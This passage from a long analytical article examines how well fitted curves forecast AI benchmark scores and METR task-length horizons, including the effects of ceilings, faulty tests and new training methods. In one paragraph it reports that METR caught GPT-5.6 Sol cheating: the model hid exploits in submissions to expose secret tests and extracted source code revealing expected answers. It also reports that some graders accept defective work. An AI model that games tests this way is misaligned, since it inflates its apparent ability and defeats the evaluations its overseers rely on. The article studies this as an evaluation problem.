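Dan and colleagues, who include staff at Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Together these make up 66% of the tasks, but not all of them had necessarily rejected correct answers, because in 223 cases the team changed only the grading files. When the team edited a task's instructions, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or solution wrote a fix from the new text alone, and the team kept the edit only if that fix passed.

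They then blocked access to the internet and graded each fix in a clean copy of the software environment. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, and each task was solved by at least one system. This is direct evidence of a ceiling at or near 100%, though memorised solutions could still have contributed.

The rise from 80.3% to 99.4% does not measure progress, because the models differ and many of the new instructions state requirements that the old ones left out. In a sample of 27 repaired instructions, 18 were for tasks that every configuration tested on the old version had failed. At least one configuration had passed each of the other 9, despite the faulty instructions.

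### Ceilings that belong to the method

A score can level off below 100% even if the test has no errors. *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) collected more than 4,800 experiments with image networks of 10 million to 10 billion parameters. Developers had pretrained the networks to classify a large set of pictures, then tested them on more than 20 other tasks. In the main comparison, each network stayed fixed, and only a simple classifier on top of it learned the new task from 1 or 25 examples per category.

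As accuracy on the pretraining task rose, accuracy on the new tasks levelled off. Abnar and colleagues fitted a power law to the relationship and extrapolated it to perfect pretraining accuracy. For most tasks, the predicted accuracy was well below 100%, and accuracy on some had already stopped rising within the measured range.

Noise in the new tasks cannot explain this, because accuracy on the same task levelled off at different heights depending on which of two image datasets the network was pretrained on. A forecaster who took the plateau for the task's ceiling would have been too pessimistic about networks with different pretraining. Some settings lowered pretraining accuracy but raised accuracy on a new task. The exact heights of the plateaus are less certain than their existence, because estimating them requires extending the fitted curve to an accuracy that no network had reached.

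Repeated sampling has a ceiling of a different kind. A developer can have a model attempt a programming problem until one attempt passes the available tests. In *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan showed that this cannot improve accuracy indefinitely if the tests sometimes accept wrong programs. Let p be the probability that an attempt is correct, r the probability that the tests reject a correct attempt, and a the probability that they accept a wrong one. The first attempt to pass is correct with probability

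p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a]

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. With the error rates that Datacurve reported for the two benchmarks, the limits are:

| Correct on a single attempt | Limit with SWE-bench Pro's tests | Limit with DeepSWE's tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 97% |
| 30% | 79% | 99% |
| 60% | 93% | 99.8% |

This assumes the same error rates for every problem and model. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often, so the limit is lower for the models that would gain most from resampling. They concluded that no number of attempts would let a weak model match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one.

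The limit is invisible if the same tests determine the score. With SWE-bench Pro's error rates, a model that writes a correct program in 10% of attempts passes the tests within 20 attempts in 96% of cases, but only half of the accepted programs are correct. A curve fitted to the pass rate would rise towards 100%, and a forecast of working programs based on it would be far too high.

Later audits have found many tests that accept incorrect work. Aggarwal and Hu cite a study of the 30 best entries on SWE-bench Verified, in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the fixes that had passed the original tests. METR (2026), which measures AI abilities, had software maintainers review fixes that passed, and reported that they would not merge many of them into their projects. This standard is stricter than correctness, because maintainers can refuse a working fix for other reasons.

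*Veritas* (2026) looked for the same weakness in benchmarks for AI agents by running deliberately flawed outputs through the official graders. Graders accepted defective work in 6 of 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 3 of 70 in a science benchmark. In τ²-bench, 33 of 146 graders rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted one whose result was nearly right. Another 24 accepted the agent that did nothing when they compared only the final state of the database.

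## Benchmark forecasts compared with what happened

Several forecasters have predicted benchmark scores from a chance level, an assumed ceiling and a fitted curve, and some of their target dates have passed. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden estimated how much more compute than GPT-3 a similar model would need to get nearly perfect scores on the benchmarks in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper.

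### A forecast from GPT-3's scores

OpenAI had tested eight models of different sizes on benchmarks in 11 categories, including translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. Finnveden turned the scores into a forecast in five steps:

1. He normalised each score, taking as the chance level the result of guessing at random or always giving the most common answer. Where he had a figure for human performance, he set the maximum about 5% above it.
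2. He gave every category equal weight in the average. Arithmetic had the most benchmarks, and its sudden improvement would otherwise have distorted the trend.
3. He plotted the scores against the logarithm of each model's loss on held-out text.
4. He extended the trends with straight lines and with sigmoids running from 0 to 1.
5. He converted the loss into compute with the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues.

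He used loss instead of model size because OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens. This was more data than was efficient for the small models and made them unusually good for their size, so a plot against size would have understated the benefit of scaling. His method assumes that two models with the same loss do equally well on benchmarks, however they reached it.

Finnveden had no good data for translation and made a rough guess of 55% for the maximum score on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations.

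Forecasts depend heavily on whether the fitted curve is a line or a sigmoid. If the normalised score is 0.5 and is rising by 0.1 per tenfold increase in compute, a straight line reaches 0.95 after 4.5 orders of magnitude. A sigmoid with the same value and slope at that point reaches 0.95 after 7.4.

Finnveden expected the straight lines to be too optimistic above 90%, though perhaps accurate below that. He preferred the sigmoids as a median guess but thought they were more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic, because they level off soon and the data still looked straight. He fitted neither curve to ANLI, a set of questions written so that earlier models would get them wrong, because only the largest GPT-3 model had begun to improve on it.

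The last step had to address the conflict between Kaplan's laws for compute and data. He used the law that combines model size with data, and assumed that models beyond about a trillion parameters would read each token once. He concluded that near-optimal scores were at least three orders of magnitude of compute away, at a cost of around $1 billion in 2020. If developers simply kept scaling, he thought they would more likely than not reach those scores after five to six orders of magnitude, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Allowing for better software and possible data shortages lowered his estimate by about one order of magnitude.

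At his price of 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, $1 billion buys 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP and $100 billion buys 2.4 × 10^28.

This forecast extends to losses below a plausible limit. In Finnveden's extrapolation, compute (C) grows as N^1.74 and loss falls as N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters, so loss falls as C^(−0.044). Five to six orders of magnitude more compute would reduce loss from GPT-3's 1.73 nats per token to about 1 nat. Both versions of the Chinchilla fit put the minimum achievable loss far above that, at 1.69 and 1.82 nats, although their text and tokens differ from GPT-3's.

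Finnveden expected that if the loss levelled off, scores would keep improving with compute much as before, because he thought the steady relationship was between the reducible parts of the loss and of the benchmark error. If so, a floor under the loss would make the labels on his axis wrong but not his forecast of scores from compute.

### Checks against PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4

Google's PaLM provided the first test. In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022), Finnveden kept the sigmoids he had fitted to the GPT-3 models and added PaLM's scores:

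| Compared with the sigmoid | Categories |
|---|---|
| Above | SuperGLUE (a suite of language-understanding tests) |
| On trend | common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension |
| Below | completing passages, Winograd (working out what a pronoun refers to), question answering |

The average was almost exactly on trend. Finnveden considered this weak evidence because the category weights were arbitrary. He also pointed out that training methods should have improved in the two years since GPT-3, so a model on the trend was arguably a little below it after accounting for those improvements.

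The test also covered only a small part of the forecast's range. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, PaLM took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about eight times as much as GPT-3, whereas the forecast covered at least three orders of magnitude of compute. Google had not published a comparable loss, so Finnveden inferred PaLM's position on the axis from Kaplan's laws, which Hoffmann and colleagues had by then shown to be a poor guide to dividing compute between model size and training data.

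Readers asked how much sooner the Chinchilla rule would bring high scores. One reader extended the lines in the Chinchilla paper by eye and concluded that 10^25 FLOP would now achieve what had previously required 10^27. Finnveden objected that this ignored the conflict between Kaplan's laws. That conflict had already led him to assume that data would grow faster than the old rule prescribed. He could not immediately calculate a better figure, because the two papers measured loss on different text with different tokens.

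In 2023 he redrew the graph with Chinchilla's reducible loss on the horizontal axis. This made the forecast progress faster even before he added any new models, because dividing compute better between parameters and training tokens reaches the same loss with less compute. With the published constants, for example, a model with 20 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion training tokens matches GPT-3's loss using about 40% of GPT-3's compute. On the new graph, 90% of the assumed maximum was about one order of magnitude away, and 95% was about three.

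He then added Google's PaLM-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4. Leaked figures for PaLM-2 implied about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Its average was close to the trend, and mostly the same categories were above and below the trend as for PaLM.

Finnveden used an outside estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, about 65 times GPT-3's compute. OpenAI had published results for only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. GPT-4 scored above the trend on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, and below it on WinoGrande, which tests pronouns, and DROP, which tests reading with arithmetic. It matched the trend on HellaSwag and on the average of the four. Finnveden had expected better methods and fine-tuning to put GPT-4 above the trend, so he again judged the result slightly disappointing.

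By then the four benchmarks were almost saturated, so they could no longer show much about further progress. None of the 2025 forecasts described below uses them. The later part of Finnveden's forecast is also hard to score, because most developers of leading models no longer publish their training compute.

### A back-test across 36 models

Finnveden compared his curves with one new model at a time. David Owen ran a more systematic test in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), using 36 models from 11 architectures that spanned five orders of magnitude of compute. He used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its size and the amount of data it was trained on. He then converted that loss to "scaled compute", the compute needed to reach it when split optimally between model size and training data. This allows models trained on very different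 amounts of data to be plotted on the same axis.

Owen fitted curves to the scores of smaller models and used them to predict the scores of larger ones. Overall scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, were consistent with an S-curve (sigmoid). The sigmoid predictions had an average error of 6 percentage points when he extrapolated across one order of magnitude, and the error grew gradually with distance. The method required some models that already scored above chance.

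Single tasks were harder to predict than overall scores. The error was below 10% for over half of them but much larger for some, especially multiple-choice tasks. The predictions still beat chance and a simple average for each task. Overall scores are easier to predict partly because errors on different tasks can cancel out. If the errors on 25 tasks were independent and equally large, the error of the average would be a fifth as large as the error on one task.

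Owen forecast that models would reach human-level performance on BIG-Bench, which he took to be 80%, at around 6 × 10^25 FLOP of scaled compute, with about a 90% chance of reaching it by 5 × 10^26. The central forecast was three times the estimate for GPT-4, only slightly beyond the models of the time.

### How many tasks follow a predictable curve

A less favourable count comes from Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18, or 39%. They sorted the curves into six types, using informal definitions:

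| Type | Behaviour as the loss improves |
|---|---|
| Predictable | performance rises with little variation around the trend |
| Inverse | performance falls |
| Nonmonotonic | performance switches between rising and falling |
| Noisy | performance rises but varies greatly around the trend |
| Trendless | performance is flat, or noise hides any trend |
| Breakthrough | performance starts flat, rises abruptly and then levels off |

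The other 28 tasks belong to the last five types. A breakthrough curve is a sigmoid that stays within both limits, but it counts as irregular here because a forecaster who sees only the flat start cannot tell when the rise will come. Some tasks may show no trend because all the models were too weak or too similar to reveal one.

The curve that Lourie, Hu and Cho fitted to each task came from Gadre and colleagues:

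error = ε − k·e^(−γx)

Here x is the loss on validation text, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. The predicted error approaches ε at high loss, but it can fall below zero at low loss. It reaches zero at x = ln(k/ε)/γ, which is 1.39 nats when ε = 0.75, k = 3 and γ = 1, and is negative below that. The formula can therefore give an impossible forecast even for a task with a predictable curve in the measured range.

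The choice of validation text also affects how training datasets compare. On HellaSwag, models trained on two web-based datasets, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 appeared much better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching the validation text from C4 to code reversed which dataset looked better.

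Lourie, Hu and Cho then compared ten tasks that Gadre's team and another group had both used. Three showed clearly different trends in the two sets of experiments. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one set but scaled smoothly in the other, which used a different number of answer options and so had a different chance level. BoolQ, a yes/no test, looked trendless in one set only because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. The researchers excluded SIQA, one of the ten, because one version of the testing software had contained wrong answers.

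These results are compatible with Owen's because Lourie, Hu and Cho judged the shape of each curve, whereas he measured forecast error, which can be small even when a curve is noisy or flat. Both studies imply that a forecaster should check whether a single task shows a trend before extrapolating from it. Lourie, Hu and Cho add that better measurement might make more tasks predictable, and that their data come from only two projects.

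### Forecasts for software agents

Newer benchmarks test agents, which are language models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted scores for January 2026 on three of these benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified covers software repairs, and Cybench uses tasks from cybersecurity competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, scored on a scale where 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is the level of human experts.

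The first comparison tested six forecasting methods on 38 models and six older benchmarks. Two used a sigmoid to predict benchmark scores directly from training compute or release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability with a straight line, then converted it into a benchmark score with a sigmoid. That measure was either PC-1, a single number that captures most of the variation in scores across many benchmarks, or Elo, a rating from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. The table shows the root-mean-square error for the leading models, on a scale where a perfect benchmark score is 1.

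| Intermediate measure | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date may predict well because it reflects improvements in algorithms as well as growth in compute. Pimpale and colleagues used date and Elo for their forecast because nearly all leading public models had an Elo rating. Elo also has no ceiling, whereas PC-1 stops rising once models saturate all the benchmarks behind it. The back-tests covered periods as short as two months, so they are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

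The researchers assumed a ceiling of 100% for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. For RE-Bench they used 1.67, the average of the highest scores its creators thought achievable on each problem.

"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" gives separate forecasts for a simple agent built for the study and for the best agents that developers had built around each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple agent and 62% in the best public one. For January 2026, the paper predicted 54% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple agent and 87% with the best, and 55% and 66% on Cybench. It gave only one forecast for RE-Bench, a score of 0.73, because nobody had put much effort into improving agents for that benchmark.

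Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results at the end of 2025 and uses them to score a separate survey of 421 people by the website AI Digest. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, below the 87% forecast for the best agents. Cybench had reached 82%, 16 points above the forecast. On RE-Bench, Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13 on the five problems tested. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a score of 1 around December 2026, so this result was early, but it was within their 95% interval of August 2025 to May 2033.

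The survey's median forecast for RE-Bench, 1.1, was much closer. But some respondents predicted scores above the theoretical maximum, which Epoch AI calculated as 1.82 from the limits for the seven problems. Their written reasons suggest they had not considered the maximum. On Cybench, the median respondent was even more pessimistic than Pimpale and colleagues, partly because many thought developers would be reluctant to publish a high score on a hacking test.

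AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in 2025, predicted that SWE-bench Verified scores would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of that year. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that the best actual score was 74.5%. The project estimates that quantitative measures as a whole, including revenue and compute, advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace.

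### The expert panel and LiveCodeBench Pro

Experts who do not fit a curve can also be far too pessimistic. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) underestimated progress on MMLU and two other benchmarks.

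The 33% score is less precise than it looks because it represents five correct answers on a set of only 15 questions, according to a reader's comment. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved two others, bringing the total to five.

A model with a true success rate of 14% has about a 5% chance of solving at least five of 15 problems. The forecast was for the best score of any model, so the chance that at least one of several models does this is more relevant. For five such models with independent results, that chance is about 22%. Luck could therefore explain part of the gap. But the institute will score the forecast by the best result, so the 2026 outcome cannot be lower than 33%.

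### Errors from the limit and errors from new methods

SWE-bench Verified is the clearest candidate for a forecast error caused by a ceiling on scores. OpenAI's audit implies a maximum score of 83.6% if no model can pass the faulty tasks. Capping the 87% forecast at that level would remove 3.4 points of its 6-point error.

The effect could be larger for AI 2027. On a sigmoid with a ceiling of 100%, going from 72% to 85% raises the log-odds by 0.79. With a ceiling of 83.6%, the same increase in log-odds raises the score from 72% to only 78%, which would account for about 7 of the 10.5 points of error. This estimate is somewhat too high, since a curve fitted with the lower ceiling would also be steeper.

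Epoch AI doubts that faulty questions held scores down to 80%. It cites error rates of 5% to 10%, and in its own runs, 87% of the tasks were solved by at least one model. A ceiling of 90% or more would not lower the 87% forecast. However, the share of tasks solved does not establish the ceiling, because it combines the successes of many models, and some of those may come from memorised fixes or lucky matches with faulty tests.

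Ceilings cannot explain why the forecasts for Cybench and LiveCodeBench Pro were too low. Neither benchmark can have a ceiling above 100%, and a lower ceiling would usually have lowered these forecasts further. For RE-Bench, the assumed ceiling of 1.67 was below Epoch AI's 1.82, but this difference has too little effect to explain the forecast's error of 0.40. For example, a sigmoid through scores of 0.3 and 0.6 gives 0.98 at the next equal step with the lower ceiling and 1.00 with the higher one.

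New training methods are a more likely cause. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves mostly to models that had improved through larger pretraining runs. They warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because OpenAI had begun training models to reason at length before answering. One such model, o3, raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7% and on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. On RE-Bench, however, the best score rose only from 0.60 to 0.61 after o3.

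A curve fitted to release dates already includes the usual rate of improvement in methods, so those improvements cause errors only if the rate changes. A curve fitted to compute, like Finnveden's, assumes fixed methods, so better methods should push new models above it. PaLM and GPT-4 were only on the curve, which suggests that his sigmoids probably overestimated the gains from scaling alone a little.

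| Forecast | Limit assumed | Prediction | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnveden, average of GPT-3 benchmarks | about 5% above human performance | sigmoid trend at the compute of PaLM and GPT-4 | on trend, on only four benchmarks for GPT-4 | slightly too optimistic after allowing for better methods |
| Pimpale and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 87% | 80.9% | too optimistic |
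| Pimpale and colleagues, Cybench | 100% | 66% | 82% | too pessimistic |
| Pimpale and colleagues, RE-Bench | 1.67 | 0.73 | 1.13 on five of seven problems | too pessimistic |
| AI 2027, SWE-bench Verified | none stated | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | too optimistic |
| AI Digest survey, SWE-bench Verified | about 90% for some respondents | 88% | 80.9% | too optimistic |
| AI Digest survey, Cybench | none stated | 62% | 82% | too pessimistic |
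| AI Digest survey, OSWorld (computer use) | none stated | 60% | 72.6% | too pessimistic |
| AI Digest survey, FrontierMath | none stated | 40% | 40.7% | almost none |
| AI Digest survey, RE-Bench | none stated | 1.1 | 1.13 on five of seven problems | almost none |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, LiveCodeBench Pro Hard | none stated | 14% in 2026 | at least 33% | too pessimistic |

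## Forecasts of human-level text and of task length

Percentage scores stop being useful once models get close to the maximum score. Two well-known forecasts instead extrapolate a length, which has no upper limit. One uses the length of text a model can write before an expert recognises it as machine-made, and the other uses the length of task a model can complete.

### From reducible loss to a length of text

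In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) asked how much training compute would be enough for human-level work. Their method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, assumes that a model is at least as competent as human experts if an expert judge cannot tell its work from theirs.

Imagine an ideal judge who knows the exact probability that human writers and the model give to every token. The judge reads a text one token at a time and adds ln(p/q) to a running total, where p is the human probability and q the model's. If a person wrote the text, the total rises on average by the KL divergence per token, which is the reducible loss L − E. The judge starts at even odds and stops on reaching a confidence of γ either way. The average number of tokens this takes is about

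k = s · (2γ − 1) · ln(γ/(1 − γ)) / (L − E)

The factor 2γ − 1 accounts for the times the judge stops at the wrong answer. The slowdown s is how many times as much text a human expert needs as the ideal judge.

At 90% confidence, the product of the two terms containing γ is 1.76 nats. With its published constants, Chinchilla has a reducible loss of 0.23 nats, so the ideal judge needs about 8 tokens and an expert with a slowdown of 50 needs about 380. For that expert to need 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a scientific paper, a model's reducible loss must fall to 50 × 1.76 / 10,000 = 0.0088 nats. By the Chinchilla formula, that takes about 7 × 10^32 FLOP, a billion times Chinchilla's compute.

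Barnett and Besiroglu call the result a soft upper bound. They argue that a model that passes for an expert is competent, so competence should require no more compute than imitation. It may require less, because a model can be competent without passing for an expert. A Go program, for example, can play very well in a style no human would use.

They used ranges rather than single values for the length and the slowdown. Estimates by Epoch AI's staff gave a 15th to 85th percentile range of about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for the length, and 10 to 289 for the slowdown. If the two are independent, these ranges alone spread the required compute over about 14 orders of magnitude. The forecasters had to revise the resulting distribution upward because part of it lay below 10^25 FLOP, a level developers had already reached without producing the transformative AI being forecast.

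### What the bound depends on

The floor matters more here than in most forecasts, because the target lies so close to it. The table uses a slowdown of 50 and compares the original Chinchilla constants with the refit by Besiroglu and other colleagues:

| Length of text | Compute with the original constants | Compute with the refit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
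| 10,000 tokens | 7 × 10^32 FLOP | 6 × 10^30 FLOP |
| 100,000 tokens | 2 × 10^39 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^36 FLOP |

At 10,000 tokens, the two sets of constants give results that differ by a factor of more than 100. A small error in the assumed floor can also make the forecast of length very inaccurate. Suppose a developer trains a model to within 0.0088 nats of the assumed floor, but the true floor is 0.05 nats lower. The real gap is then 0.0588 nats, and the expert needs about 1,500 tokens instead of 10,000.

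A more basic objection is that E may exceed the entropy of text, for example because the model's context window is limited. Part of the divergence would then remain at any scale, and the supposed upper bound would be too low.

The loss also describes only how well a judge does on human text. On the model's own text, the relevant divergence is the reverse, that of the model's distribution from the human one. A single token that no person would write can reveal that the text is the model's, even if the chance of producing that token hardly affects the loss.

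The choice of text is another weak point. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that the Chinchilla law applies only to the model and dataset it was derived from, and a law fitted to scientific papers might have different constants. A good new paper also goes beyond earlier ones, so a model that reproduces the distribution of existing papers might only rephrase what people already know. The best reply is that nobody can imitate long technical texts well without getting the reasoning right. But a judge who sees only the text cannot check whether anyone ran the experiments it describes. A model could pass by inventing plausible results, so imitation would not imply competence.

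The method depends on how well people can *detect* a model, not on how well they can predict text. Some people object that a low loss is a strange standard for human-level ability because language models already predict the next token better than people do, but the method doesn't require people to be better predictors.

A more serious problem is that models may not need imitation to become competent. If they can become competent in another way, such as through reinforcement learning, the bound could be correct but far too high to predict when that will happen. Reaching the bound may also be impractical, because at 7 × 10^32 FLOP the Chinchilla formula gives about 2 × 10^17 training tokens, 150,000 times as many as Chinchilla had.

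Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to narrow the range. Volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. Comparing their stopping points with the ideal judge's would measure the slowdown and show whether it is the same for different models. The paper reports no such test, so its estimate of the slowdown is a guess.

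### The length of task a model can complete

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* to give benchmark results a meaning outside the benchmark. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks, then had models attempt the same tasks.

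A model typically makes about eight attempts at each task, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR (2026) gives the curve fitted to these results as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls with length. Rearranging gives p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β. If h is one hour and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes.

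Each success rate lies between 0 and 1, but the horizon h is a task length, which has no upper bound. A model that passes every task in the suite has no finite horizon, because raising h always improves the fit.

### Where the task suite runs out

The tasks limit what METR can measure. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Only 5 of the 228 take 16 hours or longer. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

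To see why, suppose that the horizon depended only on five 20-hour tasks, with β equal to 1. A model that passed three would have a horizon of 30 hours, one that passed four would have a horizon of 80 hours, and one that passed all five would have an infinite horizon. Shorter tasks make the actual estimate more stable, but only because the fit assumes that the same curve applies at every task length.

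That assumption can also make an estimate too low. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task of two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. There were only 14 tasks in the relevant range.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a model's repeated attempts at the same task all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, whereas independent attempts would do so in about 60%. Eight attempts at each of five tasks therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of 40 tasks. METR had no valid measurement of human time for 29% of the suite, so the times for those tasks are expert estimates.

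The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was even less certain because the model cheated. METR (2026) found that in one task it hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. The estimated horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success, while an intermediate treatment gives 71 hours. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

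METR's newest update, published in November 2026, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), which also reported that capabilities were getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgment. In one such task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

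### Exponential, faster, or levelling off

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential trend, which is a straight line when the logarithm of the horizon is plotted against release date, fit the data with an R² of 0.98. They predicted that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

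*METR Time Horizons* estimates that task length has since grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and finds a similar speed-up in Epoch AI's capabilities index. This could be a shift to a faster exponential, or the start of growth that keeps accelerating.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that growth in time horizons will continue to accelerate. People, like models, fail more often on longer tasks, so a fixed success rate of 50% may be an unfair standard. The post instead defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than people. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period. The trend suggested that models would reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027.

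Growth of this kind can reach infinity in a finite time. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4/0.1 = 40 months. A horizon measured against people can in principle be infinite, which would mean that the model is more reliable than people at tasks of every length. But the estimate depends on human failure rates, which METR has not emphasised in its results.

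Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that growth could already be slowing. They took METR's estimates for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid to the horizon itself. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a version for the ICML conference, keeps the claim that the midpoint has passed.

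The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is biased towards the sigmoid, because they chose its constants to minimise this error, whereas METR minimises the error in the logarithm of the horizon. A 10% miss on a two-hour horizon counts the same as a 10% miss on a two-minute one under METR's measure, but 3,600 times as much under mean squared error, so the last few models largely determine the sigmoid's fit.

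Because a sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint, the fit implied that horizons would never exceed double their June 2025 level. An exponential through the same midpoint, doubling every seven months, would pass that ceiling in January 2026, so the fit could soon be tested.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a second model, in which the horizon is the product of two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for reasoning. The midpoint was in November 2024 for base models and in June 2026 for reasoning, four months after the paper appeared. They proved that a product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced midpoints keeps rising rapidly until the last midpoint and then flattens. On this view, exponential growth continues only if new breakthroughs keep arriving. A forecaster cannot tell from the proof whether reasoning is the last breakthrough.

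*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curve shapes to the results from the 228 tasks. The curves matched the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. In the exponential fit, task length doubled every 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1.

The shape of the growth curve also depends on the unit of measurement. METR's formula expresses a model's ability as ln h, so steady gains in ability produce exponential growth in h. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody can say whether AI is "improving exponentially" without a scale on which each additional unit always means the same improvement.

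Nguyen and Fithian found a specific case of this problem. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They do not dispute the exponential trend in the measured horizons, but they see no reason why the relationship between human time and difficulty should stay the same beyond the longest tasks in the suite, which take about 30 hours.

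### What later measurements showed

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* shows that the next model released after the analysis did not fit the simple sigmoid. METR estimated a task length of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5, released only two and a half months earlier.

Extrapolating the exponential at its old pace also gave forecasts that were too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this was much too conservative. The evidence was noisy, with a 95% interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the lower end was slightly above the estimate for Opus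 4.5.

METR's investigation of Anthropic provides evidence of further acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) A single doubling of the rate could reflect a new, steeper exponential, so it does not show that the rate will keep rising. The estimate also concerns only one company, and Anthropic redacted some of the key findings.

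Task horizons measured on real work are shorter than the benchmark horizons but do not show a plateau. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. A logistic curve through each month's two rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months.

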